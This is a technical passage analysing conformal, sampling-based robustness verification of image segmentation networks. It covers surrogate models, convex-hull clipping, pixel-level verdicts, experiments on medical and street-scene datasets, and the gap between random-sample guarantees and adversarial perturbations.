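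For a whole image, the mismatch is far greater. The darkening perturbations of the CamVid picture have 124,416 coefficients, so the network's outputs lie on a surface with at most that many dimensions, while the box around them has 8,294,400. Almost every point in the box is a combination of logits that the network cannot produce from any image in the perturbation set.

Poor scaling can also enlarge the box. Suppose the building logit had barely moved in the three training runs, so that its scale was 0.002 instead of 0.02. The last calibration run would then score 9 instead of 0.9, and the threshold would rise from 1.5 to 9. The intervals for sky and tree would become six times as wide, although neither logit had behaved differently. The floor $\tau^*$ prevents division by zero but does little to prevent this widening. If a logit stays constant in training and later moves by the average deviation,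 its output scores 100,000. If the threshold is the second-highest of 8,000 calibration scores, one such output would do no harm, but two would make the entire box useless. A logit that the perturbations cannot affect is harmless, because its deviation stays at zero.

Hashemi and colleagues also argue that conformal inference becomes more conservative in a high-dimensional space because many more output distributions are compatible with the observed calibration scores. NNV3's documentation repeats this argument.

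Two imaginary networks with two logits each illustrate why the premise is right. Let $s$ be a random size. The first network's logits always deviate from the centre by $(s,s)$ or $(-s,-s)$, while the second network's deviation can fall anywhere on the edge of a square with half-width $s$. With equal scales, both networks have the same distribution of scores, so calibration gives them the same box, apart from chance differences between samples, even though the first network's outputs lie on one diagonal of the box and the second's spread over all of it.

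But the box covers both networks equally often, so the many compatible distributions do not push coverage above its target. They only mean that the box can be much larger than a particular network needs, which is a more general form of the shape problem and not an additional source of slack. Once the score is fixed, calibration can change the size of the box but not its shape, so more calibration samples will make the threshold more precise without removing the empty space. A tighter set requires a score that reflects how the outputs vary, and a surrogate model can supply one.

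An experiment by Hashemi and colleagues shows that the share of new outputs falling outside a set is a poor measure of how tight the set is. They took a network with 60 hidden layers, 784 inputs and only two outputs, and calibrated a box on 200,000 samples, with two scores above the threshold. The rank formula predicts that 0.0015 percent of new outputs will fall outside the box, and in a million new runs 0.0013 percent did. They then used a surrogate model to build a tighter set with the same coverage and confidence, and 0.0012 percent of outputs fell outside it.

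## Tighter output sets from surrogate models and clipping

A few changes to an image often move many logits together, so a simpler surrogate model can predict much of the variation in a segmentation network's output. If the analyst can bound all of the surrogate's outputs, as in the flowpipe methods, only its errors need to be calibrated. These errors are usually much smaller than the network's outputs, so the calibrated box is smaller. The bound on the surrogate's outputs also captures how the logits vary together, which a box cannot do.

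Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the surrogate and $q(x') = f(x') - g(x')$ the surrogate's error on a perturbed image $x'$. The analyst computes a set $\mathbf{R}_g$ that contains $g(x')$ for every $x'$ in the perturbation set. Applying the scaled maximum score to $q$ instead of $f$ then gives a box $\mathbf{E}$ that contains the error with the chosen coverage and confidence. Since $f = g + q$, the reachable set of the network is the Minkowski sum of the two sets, which consists of every sum of a point from one and a point from the other:

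$$\mathbf{R}_g \oplus \mathbf{E} = \{\, a + b \;:\; a \in \mathbf{R}_g,\; b \in \mathbf{E} \,\}.$$

With a single output, adding the interval [−0.1, 0.1] to [1, 2] gives [0.9, 2.1]. *PCA-DDReach* calls the error set in the 2024 flowpipe method an "inflating hypercube" because adding it enlarges the surrogate's reachable set.

### Why coverage carries over

Take any perturbed image $x'$. The surrogate's output $g(x')$ lies in $\mathbf{R}_g$ without exception. If the error $q(x')$ also lies in $\mathbf{E}$, then $f(x')$ is the sum of a point in $\mathbf{R}_g$ and a point in $\mathbf{E}$, so it lies in the Minkowski sum. Therefore

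$$\Pr\left[f(x') \in \mathbf{R}_g \oplus \mathbf{E}\right] \;\ge\; \Pr\left[q(x') \in \mathbf{E}\right].$$

This inequality holds for each calibration set separately, so whenever the error box has 99.9 percent coverage, the sum does too. The guarantee for the sum therefore has the same confidence. There are no failure probabilities to add up because only the error box can fail.

The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate, although larger errors give a larger set. The guarantee requires the surrogate to be fixed before calibration begins and $\mathbf{R}_g$ to contain the surrogate's output for every image that the sampling distribution can produce.

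Coverage can also exceed that of the error box, because an output whose error falls outside $\mathbf{E}$ may still lie in the sum if it is close enough to another point of $\mathbf{R}_g$.

### A small ReLU network and its star set

The surrogate must imitate the network and have a reachable set that a computer can bound. The NeurIPS 2025 method by Hashemi and colleagues uses a small ReLU network $g_2$, in which each hidden unit replaces negative values with zero. According to NNV3's documentation, this network takes the perturbation coefficients $\lambda$ as input instead of the image. It predicts $N$ numbers that summarize the output, and a matrix $A$ expands them into logits, so the surrogate is $g = A\,g_2(\lambda)$.

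A star set describes the surrogate's possible outputs. Tumlin and colleagues define one by an anchor $c$, a list of generators $v_1, \dots, v_p$ and linear constraints on the coefficients:

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

An image plus weighted noise images already has this form, with the original image as the anchor, the noise images as the generators, and the bounds on $\lambda$ as the constraints.

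The analysis passes the star through the surrogate one layer at a time. A linear layer only transforms the anchor and generators, so the new star is exact. A ReLU unit is equally simple if its input has the same sign throughout the star, because it leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If the input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star into two, one for each sign, so $k$ such units can produce up to $2^k$ stars.

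An approximate method keeps a single star by enclosing the graph of the unit's output in a triangle. If the input $x$ ranges from −1 to 3, the method introduces a new coefficient $z$ for the unit's output and requires $z \ge 0$, $z \ge x$ and $z \le \tfrac{3}{4}(x+1)$. These constraints allow every true output and some impossible ones. Finding the range of $x$ requires solving two linear programs, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. To save time, *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks* lets users choose what percentage of these programs to solve.

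The exact method can take too long even on small networks. Tumlin and colleagues tested it and the approximate method on 20 problems from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The exact method settled 11 problems and ran out of time on the other nine. The approximate method settled 13 in an average of 0.7 seconds per problem and left seven undecided. Even the relaxed method may be intractable for large segmentation networks, according to NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*. Using the surrogate confines this analysis to a network that the analyst can make as small as necessary.

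A linear surrogate avoids splitting because a single matrix multiplication gives its reachable set. NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* offers both types and recommends the linear one for networks that behave almost linearly within the perturbation set.

The analyst inflates the star by adding one generator per logit for the error box, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. The result is another star set, so existing software can check it against a specification. Tumlin and colleagues did this for TinyYOLO, the object detector mentioned earlier, using 9,230 calibration samples for each of three properties. Each check took about two minutes and found no overlap between the reachable set and the outputs that would violate the property. Unlike an ordinary star-set proof, this result holds only with the coverage and confidence set by the calibration.

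### Where the ReLU surrogate stops working

The darkening perturbation of the CamVid picture has 124,416 coefficients, so even a linear surrogate would need 124,417 parameters for each number it predicts, too many for 4,000 training samples to determine. It could fit the training data perfectly and still predict new outputs badly. A larger ReLU network might approximate the original more closely, but it would need more data and have more units whose input can take either sign. According to NNV3's documentation, the method falls back to the plain box when the perturbation has very many dimensions.

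Memory is another limit, because a star with one generator per coefficient and one entry per CamVid logit contains about a trillion numbers, or 4 terabytes in single precision. Storing $A$ separately avoids this, but computing the range of every logit would still take about 16.6 million linear programs. Tumlin and colleagues also report that the memory for the inflated set grows with the number of outputs, and that each output constraint requires another linear program.

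The surrogate also needs a perturbation that can be described by a few parameters, preferably with linear bounds. A brightness change or a rotation requires one parameter, while independent noise on every colour channel at every pixel of a CamVid image requires 2,073,600 parameters. A Euclidean ball is also harder to handle because its boundary is curved, so a finite number of linear constraints can enclose it only approximately.

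### The clipping block

The later method by Hashemi and colleagues needs neither a second network nor a list of parameters. It starts with $t$ training outputs $y_1, \dots, y_t$ and takes their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages:

$$\mathbf{CH} = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_j y_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0,\; \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_j = 1 \Big\}.$$

For two outputs, this is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. The clipping block, written $\mathbf{CLP}$, moves each new output to the nearest point of the hull and leaves it unchanged if it is already inside. The surrogate is

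$$g(x') = \mathbf{CLP}\big(f(x')\big).$$

This surrogate contains the whole original network, so it takes at least as much computation to run. But its outputs always lie in the hull, whatever happens inside the network, so the analyst has a deterministic bound on them without examining the network's layers. Clipping is used only in the analysis, and the network in use still produces its ordinary logits.

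Finding the nearest point is an optimization problem, and its difficulty depends on the distance measure. Hashemi and colleagues minimize the largest difference in any coordinate:

$$\min_{\alpha,\, s} \; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad -s \le y(k) - \sum_{j} \alpha_j y_j(k) \le s \ \text{ for every } k,$$

with the same conditions on $\alpha$ as in the hull. This is a linear program. Euclidean distance leads to a quadratic program instead, which ran out of memory on OCTA-500, a collection of retinal scans, on a machine with 540 gigabytes. An alternative solver for the quadratic program overloaded the processor with competing threads.

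Clipping can also handle perturbations of the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues used it on CamVid images with perturbations confined to a Euclidean ball. A surrogate that takes coefficients as input would need more than two million of them in this case.

Hashemi and colleagues build the hull from 4,000 training outputs, half the number they use for calibration. In principle, they need only the hull's corners, since all the other training outputs are weighted averages of the corners. But for $t$ points in $n$ dimensions, the usual algorithms for finding corners take on the order of $t^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ steps, which is about $10^{18}$ for 4,000 points in ten dimensions, so the researchers keep all the points.

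The range of a logit is easier to compute. A logit's value anywhere on the hull is a weighted average of its values at the 4,000 points, so its highest and lowest values on the hull are its highest and lowest values among those points. The error box then widens this range on both sides.

### The same example with two logits

The earlier box example can be repeated with clipping. Leave out the building logit, which stayed far below the other two. The training outputs for sky and tree are (0.60, 0.46), (0.70, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.54). All three lie on one line, so their hull is the segment from the first to the last. For simplicity, let the error box have its centre at zero and the same scale for both logits. The four calibration outputs then give:

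| Sky, tree | Nearest point of the hull | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82, 0.54 | 0.800, 0.540 | 0.020, 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 0.65, 0.44 | 0.621, 0.469 | 0.029, −0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.72, 0.52 | 0.729, 0.511 | −0.009, 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.66, 0.49 | 0.664, 0.486 | −0.004, 0.004 | 0.004 |

With the largest score as the threshold, marginal coverage is four fifths, as it was for the plain box. The reachable set is the segment widened by 0.029 in each coordinate. Along the segment, the value for sky is at least 0.14 higher than the value for tree. The worst permitted error lowers sky and raises tree by 0.029 each, which still leaves sky about 0.08 higher. The plain box included points where tree was higher than sky. The new set has an area of 0.019, compared with 0.036 for the plain box.

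The improvement comes mainly from the shape. Taken separately, sky ranges from 0.571 to 0.829 and tree from 0.431 to 0.569. Sky's range is narrower than in the plain box, but tree's is slightly wider. Comparing only these two ranges puts sky ahead by 0.003 and loses nearly all of the lead.

There is a simple reason for the mixed result. If $\tau_k$ is a logit's largest training deviation and $R_\ell$ the plain box's threshold, the plain box has half-width $\tau_k R_\ell$. When the hull is symmetric about the centre, clipping gives a half-width of $\tau_k + \sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the half-width of the error box. Clipping therefore narrows the range only if

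$$\sigma_k < \tau_k (R_\ell - 1).$$

Here $R_\ell$ is 1.5, so the limit is 0.05 for sky and 0.02 for tree. The error of 0.029 lies between the two.

### Compressing the logits

For a CamVid image, the linear program above would have 4,001 unknowns and more than 16 million constraints, and the analyst would have to solve it for each of 8,000 calibration outputs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compress the logits before clipping, using principal component analysis to keep only each output's coordinates along the first $N$ directions.

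A textbook version of the calculation uses a matrix with one row and one column per logit. For CamVid this matrix would occupy about 275 terabytes in single precision. Deflation avoids it by finding one direction at a time. Starting with $z_j = y_j$, the algorithm of Hashemi and colleagues looks for the unit vector $a$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=1}^{t} \left(a^\top z_j\right)^2 .$$

It adjusts $a$ in small steps that increase this quantity. Once it has a direction, it removes that component from every training output,

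$$z_j \leftarrow z_j - (a^\top z_j)\, a ,$$

and repeats the search on what remains. After $N$ rounds, the directions form the columns of the matrix $A$. As printed, the algorithm doesn't subtract the average output first, as ordinary principal component analysis does, so its first direction may largely follow the average.

Hashemi and colleagues argue that the search is certain to reach the best direction because the objective has no local maximum below the global one. A search with a finite number of steps only approximates that direction, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, since the analyst fixes $A$ before calibration. With just 4,000 training outputs, the analyst could also compute the same directions without deflation, from a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of inner products.

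The clipping block now works on the compressed coordinates, and the surrogate becomes

$$g(x') = A \; \mathbf{CLP}\big(A^\top f(x')\big).$$

With compression, the linear program finds the point of the hull that minimizes the largest error over the compressed coordinates rather than over the logits. Because each compressed coordinate affects many logits, this point may not be the best one for the logits. The final set can therefore be larger, but it remains valid.

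### Why the error must include what compression loses

Let $y = f(x')$ be the output and $v = A^\top y$ its compressed form. If the columns of $A$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the surrogate's error has two parts:

$$y - g(x') = \underbrace{\left(y - A A^\top y\right)}_{\text{lost in compression}} + \underbrace{A\left(v - \mathbf{CLP}(v)\right)}_{\text{moved by clipping}} .$$

Calibrating only the clipping error would give a set that lies within the span of the $N$ chosen directions. A network output almost always has some component outside that span, so the set could miss nearly every output. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the full difference between $f$ and $g$, measured on the original logits.

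The two-logit example shows this problem if the analyst keeps only one direction. The algorithm then finds the direction (0.815, 0.579), and every compressed output expands to a point on the line through the origin in that direction. None of the seven outputs lies on this line. For example, compressing and expanding the training output (0.60, 0.46) gives (0.616, 0.438). Clipping moves only one of the four calibration outputs, so the other three have zero clipping error. However, a set built from these errors alone would contain none of the seven outputs.

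With the full error, the largest calibration score is 0.033. Widening the clipped part of the line by this amount gives a valid set with an area of 0.024, which is larger than the 0.019 without compression but smaller than the plain box. Sky's smallest lead happens to increase to 0.11.

The analyst needs a sample separate from both the hull and the calibration data to compute the centre and scales of the error box. Every training output lies in the hull, so without compression its error is zero. Scales computed from the training outputs would then all be zero, as would the minimum scale $\tau^*$, which is a fraction of the average deviation. With compression, the training outputs would have reconstruction error but no clipping error.

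### The error set is a box

Calibration bounds the error in each logit by $c(k) \pm \sigma_k$, where $c$ is the centre of the errors and $\sigma_k$ is the logit's scale times the threshold. If $e_k$ is the unit vector for logit $k$, the error set is

$$\mathbf{E} = \Big\{ c + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \beta_k \sigma_k e_k \;:\; -1 \le \beta_k \le 1 \ \text{ for every } k \Big\}.$$

The appendix of Hashemi and colleagues' paper instead requires all $\beta_k$ to be positive and sum to 1. Those conditions describe a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to higher dimensions, with one corner at $c + \sigma_k e_k$ for each logit. With two logits, it is a line segment. In the first version of the example above, the segment would run from (0.029, 0) to (0, 0.029) and contain none of the four calibration errors, so the coverage proof would fail.

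This appears to be a slip in the notation, not the method. The text describes the set as a hyper-rectangle and gives each logit a range of plus or minus the full $\sigma_k$, which is correct for that shape.

### The toy test and the effect of dimension

Hashemi and colleagues used clipping to build the tighter set for the 60-layer network with two outputs. They drew each input uniformly between 0 and 1. Both the clipped set and the plain box have a coverage of 0.9999 with a confidence above 0.9999995. For clipping, they formed the hull from 4,000 outputs and used another 10,000 to set the scales.

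In the million new runs, 13 outputs fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the clipped set, a difference easily explained by chance. The test confirms that clipping preserves coverage, and a plot shows that the clipped set fits the outputs more closely than the box does.

However, the test is an easy case for a convex hull because it has only two output dimensions. Among 4,001 outputs drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to be the new one, and the new output lies outside the hull of the other 4,000 exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all 4,001. The probability that a new output falls outside the hull is therefore the expected share of corners. If the outputs were spread evenly over a square, about 22 of the 4,001 would be corners, so clipping would leave more than 99 percent of new outputs unchanged.

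In high dimensions, almost every point in a set can be a corner of its convex hull. Hashemi and colleagues expect this of most of their training outputs and give it as another reason for keeping all 4,000. By the same counting argument, most new outputs would then fall outside the hull, and the size of the final set would depend on how far clipping has to move them.

That distance can be large. Suppose the compressed outputs have 100 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. A new output typically lies about 10 units from the centre, but the hull of 4,000 earlier outputs extends only about 3.6 units in its direction. Clipping must then move the output by more than 6 units, so the surrogate accounts for less than half of its deviation from the centre. The errors stay small if most of the variation lies along a few directions, because the hull then covers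 much more of the region where outputs fall.

A smaller number of directions $N$ loses more of the output in compression, but a larger one makes 4,000 points less likely to surround the next one. The analyst can try several values of $N$ on separate data and keep the one that gives the smallest set, as long as they fix $N$ before calibration begins.

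## From output set to pixel verdicts, and what was measured

Calibration produces a region in a space with one dimension per logit. To draw conclusions about labels, Hashemi and colleagues project this region onto each logit, which gives every pixel one interval per class. They then compare each pixel's intervals to reach a verdict of robust, non-robust or unknown.

### From intervals to a verdict

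With the clipping method, the projection needs no optimization. Let $\hat{y}_j$ be the $j$-th training output after compression and expansion, $c$ the centre of the errors and $\sigma_k$ the half-width of the error box for logit $k$. The interval for that logit has the ends

$$\underline{y}(k) = \min_j \hat{y}_j(k) + c(k) - \sigma_k, \qquad \overline{y}(k) = \max_j \hat{y}_j(k) + c(k) + \sigma_k .$$

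At each pixel, the algorithm picks the class whose interval has the highest lower bound. If that bound is not above the upper bounds of all the other classes, the intervals don't determine which logit is largest, and the verdict is unknown. Otherwise, the chosen class has the largest logit everywhere in the output set. The pixel is robust if this class is the network's label on the clean image, and non-robust if it is not.

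In their slides, Hashemi and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with the CamVid pixel at row 111 and column 523, which the network labels sky on the clean image. The intervals below are invented, but they show how each verdict could arise at that pixel:

| Sky | Tree | Building | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.09 to 0.15 | sky's 0.61 is above tree's 0.58 | robust |
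| 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.17 | sky's 0.56 is below tree's 0.61 | unknown |
| 0.41 to 0.50 | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.10 to 0.16 | tree's 0.53 is above sky's 0.50 | non-robust |

The networks for lung X-rays and OCTA-500 output only one logit per pixel, so there is no second logit to compare it with. The usual rule for such networks marks a pixel as foreground when its logit is above zero, which is equivalent to adding a background class whose logit is always zero. Under that rule, a pixel is unknown if the interval for its logit contains zero.

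Comparing intervals ignores the tendency of logits to move together, which the output set does capture. In the earlier two-logit example, sky led tree by at least 0.08 everywhere in the clipped set, but by only 0.003 once each logit had its own interval. The analyst could recover the full lead at little cost, because the smallest lead on a hull occurs at one of the points that define it. For classes $a$ and $b$ at the same pixel, the smallest lead of $a$ over $b$ in the whole set is

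$$\min_j \left[\hat{y}_j(a) - \hat{y}_j(b)\right] + c(a) - c(b) - \sigma_a - \sigma_b .$$

With 4,000 training outputs and 11 rival classes, this takes about 30 billion subtractions for a CamVid image, which is a modest amount of work for a graphics processor. Coverage stays the same. The published algorithm compares intervals instead, so it can return "unknown" for pixels whose verdict the output set would determine.

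### Why the verdicts hold together

Suppose a new output lies in the reachable set, so that every logit lies in its interval. At a robust pixel with clean label $l^*$, any other class $l$ then satisfies

$$y(l^*) \;\ge\; \underline{y}(l^*) \;>\; \overline{y}(l) \;\ge\; y(l),$$

and the label is $l^*$. The same supposition settles every robust pixel at once. The probability that all of them keep their labels together is therefore at least the coverage of the reachable set, with the same confidence.

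A separate 99.9 percent guarantee for each pixel would be much weaker. With 600,000 robust pixels, it would allow an average of 600 label changes per perturbed image. The joint guarantee allows label changes among the robust pixels in only one perturbed image in a thousand on average, though it doesn't limit how many change in that image.

Hashemi and colleagues summarize the verdicts as a robustness value, the percentage of pixels that are robust:

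$$RV = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{robust}}}{N_{\text{pixels}}} .$$

When the new output lies in the reachable set, this percentage is a lower bound on how much of the mask stays the same, because unknown pixels may also keep their labels.

The denominator of the robustness value includes every pixel in the image, however little the perturbation affects it. On a 512 by 512 X-ray, for instance, if a band of 10,000 pixels along the edges of the lungs were unknown, the robustness value would be 96 percent even though the method had failed to certify any part of the outline.

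### Definitions over all perturbations

The paper defines its verdicts over every image in the perturbation set, but its calibration supports a guarantee only about images drawn from the sampling distribution $\mathcal{W}$.

| Verdict | Definition in the paper | What the algorithm establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | every perturbation keeps the label | a random perturbation keeps it, jointly with all other robust pixels, with the stated coverage and confidence |
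| Non-robust | every perturbation changes the label | a random perturbation changes it, within the same joint guarantee |
| Unknown | some perturbations keep the label and others change it | the intervals overlap |

The algorithm can classify a pixel as robust even though some rare perturbation changes its label. An unknown pixel's intervals may overlap even when no perturbation changes its label. NNV3's documentation attributes this overlap to the looseness of the output set.

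"Non-robust" also has an unusually narrow meaning. The definition counts a pixel as unknown if an attacker can change its label with some perturbations but not with others. The analyst could separate many of these pixels from the other unknowns without extra network runs. A CamVid analysis already includes about 12,000 runs, and a single run in which a pixel's label changes proves with certainty that the pixel does not meet the paper's strict definition of robust.

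A ball around the clean image includes the clean image itself, where every pixel has its original label. No pixel in a ball experiment can therefore meet the strict definition of non-robust, although the algorithm can still return that verdict if the probabilistic set misses the clean output. In the darkening experiments, even the mildest setting darkens the chosen pixels, so the perturbation set excludes the clean photograph and non-robust pixels can exist.

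### Experiments on X-rays, retinal scans and street scenes

Hashemi and colleagues ran two series of experiments on three trained networks, averaging robustness over 200 test images each time. In the first series, they perturbed the whole image within a ball and varied the ball's radius. In the second, they darkened randomly chosen bright pixels and varied the number of pixels.

| | Lung X-rays | OCTA-500 | CamVid |
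|---|---|---|---|
| Network | UNet1 | UNet2 | BiSeNet |
| Parameters | 14.8 million | 5.5 million | 12.5 million |
| Logits per output | 262,144 | 92,416 | 8,294,400 |
| Limit in the ball experiments | Euclidean distance | largest change at any pixel | Euclidean distance |
| Coverage and confidence | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| Average time per image | 5.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 18.3 minutes |

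The analyses ran on a machine with 112 processors, 512 gigabytes of memory and a graphics card with 48 gigabytes. Two deterministic tools ran out of memory on the same networks and hardware. The paper also tests a fourth network, on Cityscapes, to compare the plain box with randomized smoothing.

The paper plots the robustness values against the radius and the number of darkened pixels, but doesn't list them as numbers. At the measured 18.3 minutes per image, one setting on 200 CamVid images takes 61 hours if the images run one after another. That is fast enough for auditing a network before release, but too slow for checking images as a car drives.

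According to Hashemi and colleagues, the running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image and on the calibration settings, and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation. The OCTA-500 result shows that this can't be the whole explanation, because UNet2 has the fewest parameters and the smallest output of the three networks, yet its analysis took longer than UNet1's. The linear programs for clipping may account for some of the difference. NNV's *Semantic Segmentation* lists much shorter times for the same three networks at the same coverage: 4 minutes for the X-rays, 3.75 for OCTA-500 and 9 for CamVid. Those figures probably come from the earlier version with a small ReLU surrogate.

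In the darkening experiments, the perturbation magnitude is 5/255, and full darkening sets a colour channel to zero. The magnitude therefore appears to be the width of the permitted range, which would put every chosen channel between 0 and 5/255. If so, the chosen pixels are almost black in every sample, and the samples differ much less from one another than from the clean photograph. If blackening those pixels changes a label, the label will usually change in the same way every time, and the verdict will be non-robust rather than unknown. Because the pixels are chosen at random, the pattern looks more like scattered black specks than a shadow.

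The ball experiments on CamVid change each pixel very little. The plotted radii reach about 0.59. If channel values run from 0 to 1 and a perturbation spreads evenly over the 2,073,600 channels, the typical change to a channel is 0.59 divided by 1,440, or about 0.0004. This is about a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

### How loose the intervals are

To find out how much wider the projected intervals are than the outputs require, Hashemi and colleagues sampled a million perturbed versions of one CamVid image, darkening about 41,500 pixels with a magnitude of 5/255. They recorded the lowest and highest value of every logit. The total width of these sampled ranges was 0.5328 times that of the projected intervals, so the intervals were 1.88 times as wide overall. The paper reports this check for only one image, network and perturbation because a million network runs take a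 lot of computation.

This factor can change a verdict where two classes are close. Suppose the sampled range is 0.60 to 0.72 for sky and 0.48 to 0.56 for tree, which leaves a gap of 0.04. Widening both ranges by a factor of 1.88 about their midpoints gives 0.55 to 0.77 for sky and 0.44 to 0.60 for tree. The intervals now overlap, so the pixel is unknown even though sky scored highest in all million runs. At a pixel where sky led by 2, the same widening would make no difference. The ratio alone therefore can't show how many pixels become unknown because of the looseness. It also describes only total width, so logits with wide intervals dominate it.

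Hashemi and colleagues also report that outputs fell outside the projected intervals at a rate of $3.08 \times 10^{-6}$, or about three in a million. The permitted rate is 1,000 in a million. With one of 8,000 scores above the threshold, the expected rate from calibration alone is about 250 in a million. A lucky calibration set could explain the difference, but only about three sets in 10,000 would give a rate this low. More likely, the Minkowski sum and the projection onto separate intervals loosened the bounds after calibration.

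The escape rate is given as 3.08 millionths, but counting escaped outputs over exactly a million runs would give a whole number of millionths. The number of runs may have been slightly different, or the rate may be an average over individual logits instead of whole outputs. Such an average would correspond to about 26 escaping logits per output, and could not be used to tell how many outputs had escaped.

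### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

The probabilistic mode of NNV3, which Tumlin and colleagues described in September 2026, first searches for a violation of the specification by random sampling and then builds the reachable set. NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* gives 0.99 as the default for both coverage and confidence, from which the software calculates the sample sizes. These settings require at least 459 calibration samples. They take much less computation than the segmentation experiments but allow ten times as many outputs to fall outside the reachable set.

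In their TinyYOLO test, Tumlin and colleagues raised both values to 0.999. They picked three properties at random from the benchmark's 72, each with a perturbation size of 1/255. All three checks succeeded, taking 132, 112 and 111 seconds on a computer with an RTX 5090 graphics card. Each check used the full star set rather than projecting it onto separate intervals, which would have lost information.

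Tumlin and colleagues call the test a feasibility demonstration, which is fair. If the method could verify only 28 of the 72 properties, three random draws would still all succeed about 5 percent of the time. An object detector is also a different kind of network from a segmentation network.

The toolbox reports each success as "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), meaning that it found no overlap with the outputs that would violate the specification. The word has a stricter meaning in the annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that give a tool 10 points for correctly proving a property and deduct 150 for an incorrect answer. A valid counterexample from a rival tool is enough to show that the answer was incorrect. A probabilistic UNSAT can be sound at 99.9 percent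 coverage even if such a counterexample exists.

### A test that uses only labels

An analyst who wants only a list of stable pixels could use a much simpler procedure. The argument for it follows from the binomial formula, not from an experiment.

The analyst draws, say, 4,000 perturbed images and keeps the set $C$ of pixels whose label matches the clean label in every run. With $C$ fixed, the analyst draws 8,000 fresh perturbations and counts the runs in which at least one pixel in $C$ changes its label. This hold-out test counts label changes instead of escapes, so the same binomial formula bounds the probability $p$ that a new run contains a change. If exactly one of the 8,000 runs contains a change, the test gives the same joint claim that Hashemi and colleagues derive from the logits, with the same coverage and confidence.

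The label test needs no surrogate, compression or clipping. It needs to store only one yes-or-no flag per pixel from the first sample, whereas all the logits for 4,000 CamVid outputs take up about 133 gigabytes. $C$ can also include pixels that the interval comparison leaves unknown, because a pixel enters $C$ if its label never changed in the first sample, even if its class intervals overlap.

The limit on $p$ has to come from the binomial formula, not the conformal theorem, although both contain the same sum. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) explains why. With a yes-or-no score, a conformal set either excludes "yes" or contains both answers. A set with both answers is always right but carries no information, yet it counts as a success toward the theorem's confidence. In Coppola and Mazo's example with two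 calibration points, if the event is more common than the target permits, the theorem reaches its stated confidence only through these uninformative sets. They find that three 2024 papers on the safety of control systems and robots misinterpret the theorem in this way, and they recommend a standard binomial interval instead.

The label test becomes weaker as the number of borderline pixels grows. Suppose 10,000 pixels each change their label independently with a probability of 1 in 4,001 per run. About 3,700 of them would stay stable through the first 4,000 runs and enter $C$. At least one of these would then change in about 60 percent of the fresh runs, and the test would establish almost nothing. This problem would disappear if the pixels all changed together. Even a few changes weaken the result, since five in 8,000 runs raise the limit on $p$ from 0.001 to about 0.0019. The analyst cannot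 validly remove the pixels that changed from $C$ and reuse the same count, because $C$ would then depend on the data used to test it.

Ranking the pixels avoids this problem and returns the procedure to conformal calibration. For each pixel, the analyst records $s(i,j)$, the smallest lead of the clean label over any other label in the first sample. The score of each calibration run is the largest $s(i,j)$ among the pixels whose label changed, or minus infinity if none did. The analyst computes the usual threshold $R_\ell$ on these scores and certifies every pixel with $s(i,j) > R_\ell$. A new run with a score of at most $R_\ell$ can't have changed the label of any certified pixel, so the joint guarantee holds at the coverage and confidence chosen in advance. Only an experiment could show whether this certifies more pixels than clipping on real networks.

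The full logit set is still useful for questions that go beyond label changes. It gives a range for every class at every pixel, so an analyst can see which rival class comes closest and by how much. One calibration also supports any number of later questions about the logits, such as whether the lead of road over pavement exceeds 0.5 throughout a lane, because all the answers depend on the same event. With the label test, a question chosen after seeing the results generally requires a new sample or a correction for multiple tests. A deterministic tool could also take the logit set as input and propagate the possible logits through whatever system uses the segmentation. Tumlin and colleagues note that a pipeline with one conformal step gives a verdict with that step's coverage and confidence.

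## What random sampling of perturbations leaves out

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network mislabels it. A perturbation set can contain such images and still pass a conformal analysis at 99.9 percent coverage, because the guarantee applies to random draws from the sampling distribution, while an attacker deliberately searches for images that fool the network. Suppose a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of changing a certain pixel's label. A calibration run of 8,000 draws then has a 0.992 probability of including no image that changes it. The analysis can declare the pixel robust, and be correct under its probabilistic guarantee, even though an attacker who finds one of those images can change the pixel's label.

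### A linear model with two million inputs

In a large image, the share of perturbations that change a label can be far smaller than a millionth. A linear model shows why. Let the lead of one class over another at some pixel change by $w^\top \delta$ when the image changes by $\delta$, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. Among all perturbations of length $\rho$, the one parallel to $w$ has the largest effect, $\rho\|w\|$. A random direction is almost perpendicular to $w$, and the effect of a random perturbation of the same length averages zero, with a standard deviation of

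$$\frac{\rho\,\|w\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

in $d$ dimensions. A CamVid image has 2,073,600 input numbers, and the square root of that is 1,440. A random perturbation therefore typically changes the lead by 1/1,440 of the worst case, or 0.07 percent. The effect follows a normal distribution almost exactly, so its 99.9th percentile is 3.09/1,440, about 0.2 percent of the worst case. Even the largest effect in a million draws would be only about 0.34 percent of it.

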